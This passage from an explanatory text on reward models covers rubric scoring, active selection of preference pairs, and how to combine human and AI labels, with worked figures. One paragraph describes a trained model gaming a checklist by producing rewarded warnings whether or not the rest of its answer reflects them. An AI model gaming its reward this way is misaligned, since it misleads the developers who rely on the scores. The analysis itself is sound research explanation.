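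| Sends the person to a doctor or pharmacist for a different painkiller | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Is clear and considerate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says that a low dose is safe | −5 | 0 | −5 |

If the doctor takes half an hour to write this list and five minutes to compare two answers, writing the list takes as long as six comparisons. But a model can then apply it to a thousand candidate answers. The model also needs less medical knowledge than an unaided judge, because it only has to recognise whether an answer mentions bleeding, without having to know that a good answer should.

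UltraFeedback offers some evidence that dividing a judgement into parts helps. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of what each score from 1 to 5 meant. A reward model trained on these scores predicted human choices 71.0% of the time on average across four datasets, against 69.9% for one trained on a single overall score. The difference was larger on WebGPT's comparisons, at 65.2% against 62.0%. The separate criteria may not explain all of the improvement, though, because GPT-4 saw the four answers to a prompt together when it scored the separate qualities and one at a time when it gave overall scores.

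A list can only add or subtract points for things its author thought of. Suppose an answer kindly explains the danger of ibuprofen, tells the person to ask a pharmacist about a different painkiller, and suggests taking aspirin in the meantime. The answer earns all 10 points, although aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. A doctor who read it would notice the problem immediately. She could add a criterion about aspirin, but the next answer might recommend something else she had not listed.

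Training makes such gaps more serious, because a model that earns points for a warning will learn to produce the warning, whether or not the rest of the answer reflects it. It may begin to mention bleeding in answers about every medicine. This is overoptimisation again, with a checklist in place of a learned score. Points can also add up to the wrong verdict. If consideration were worth 12 points instead of 2, the dangerous answer would score 7 and the curt one still 8, and slightly more weight on consideration would reverse the result. The doctor has to decide how much each criterion matters as well as which criteria to include.

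In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use criteria to teach a reward model which differences between answers to ignore. A language model first names the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites the answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers teaches the reward model to respond to that quality.

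The rewriting can also change an answer's length or format, and a reward model might learn to score those features instead of what makes one answer better. To counter this, the researchers also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, an accurate account of the Moon landing and an inaccurate one are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, whatever their length or format. Training on these ties should make the reward model less likely to favor an answer for its length alone.

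On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety (13.2%) and reasoning (7.2%). The result shows that criteria can help a reward model use existing human comparisons better. But a model listed the qualities, so the result doesn't measure how much an expert's list would add.

Some criteria don't need a judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with the letter rule and another without it, then record the first as the better answer to the full request. A program can check the letters, but people must still decide whether the poem is good.

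### Which pairs people should judge

If human labels are scarce, a developer can spend them on the pairs from which the reward model has most to learn. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For every pair, they estimate the gap between the two scores and a margin of error around it, and calculate

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

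People then judge the pair with the highest value. The reward model learns from the new label, and the estimates change before the next choice.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B, where a modest amount of new evidence is likely to settle the winner. A rule based only on the largest margin of error would choose pair A, even though its gap is almost certainly positive, and one based only on the smallest gap would choose pair C.

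In theory, the saving can be large. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that spreads its labels almost evenly needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 of them to get every winner right. Zhao and Jun's method needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, because it stops collecting labels for the kinds with large gaps once their winners are clear. The saving would be smaller if many kinds had small gaps.

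Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on Anthropic's comparisons, choosing 50 pairs at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. The rule consistently beat five other methods at predicting people's choices. They then used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight answers. Two other reward models, one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, generally gave higher scores to the answers picked by the reward models trained using the rule, though some of the differences could be chance. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed model with 2 billion parameters, and they leave open how much a language model would improve if trained on the better scores.

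The rule is meant to get every winner right, which isn't quite what a developer needs, because a mistake about dangerous medical advice matters far more than one about two nearly equal answers. The rule also relies on the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be wrong. If earlier judges didn't check the facts about the Great Wall, the reward model may have learned to score the false answer much higher, and the rule would then not send that comparison to anyone for review.

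### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer who uses both human and AI labels also has to decide which pairs get which kind of label. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, 8,000 routine and 2,000 hard. A model judges 95% of the routine pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly, while an expert judges 90% of both correctly. The developer can afford 1,000 expert labels.

If the developer chooses those 1,000 pairs at random, about 800 will be routine, and the expert will do slightly worse on them than the model would. The other 200 will be hard, and the expert will do much better. The net gain is only 20 correct labels. If the developer instead gives the expert 1,000 hard pairs, the gain is 300.

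The developer needs a way to recognise a hard pair. A verdict that changes when the answers swap places is one warning sign, and disagreement between different models is another. The subject can also help. Cui and colleagues' results suggest sending reasoning questions to people, at least when the judge is as weak as GPT-4 was in 2023. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts set the standard in fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes can seriously harm people.

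Human labels can also correct a biased AI judge without replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. A simple case is estimating how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's. An AI judge labels all the pairs and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is then

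human average on the sample + w × (AI average on all pairs − AI average on the sample)

If the AI judge is biased in the same way everywhere, the bias cancels out in the brackets, leaving a correction for having drawn an unusually easy or difficult sample. The best weight w depends on how closely the AI labels follow the human ones.

The benefit is smaller than the number of AI labels suggests. If both kinds of label are evenly split between the two models and agree with probability A, their correlation is 2A − 1, and with the best weight the AI labels multiply the value of the human ones by

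1 / (1 − (2A − 1)²)

When an AI judge agrees with human labels 78% of the time, adding its labels makes 400 human labels as informative as about 580, however many pairs it labels. At 90% agreement, the equivalent is about 1,100. A developer may therefore gain more from a better AI judge than from more AI labels.

This correction requires a random sample, which conflicts with sending people only the hard pairs. A developer needs to set aside some human labels for randomly chosen pairs, including many that look easy. If people see only the pairs on which models disagree, they will miss the mistakes that all the models make.
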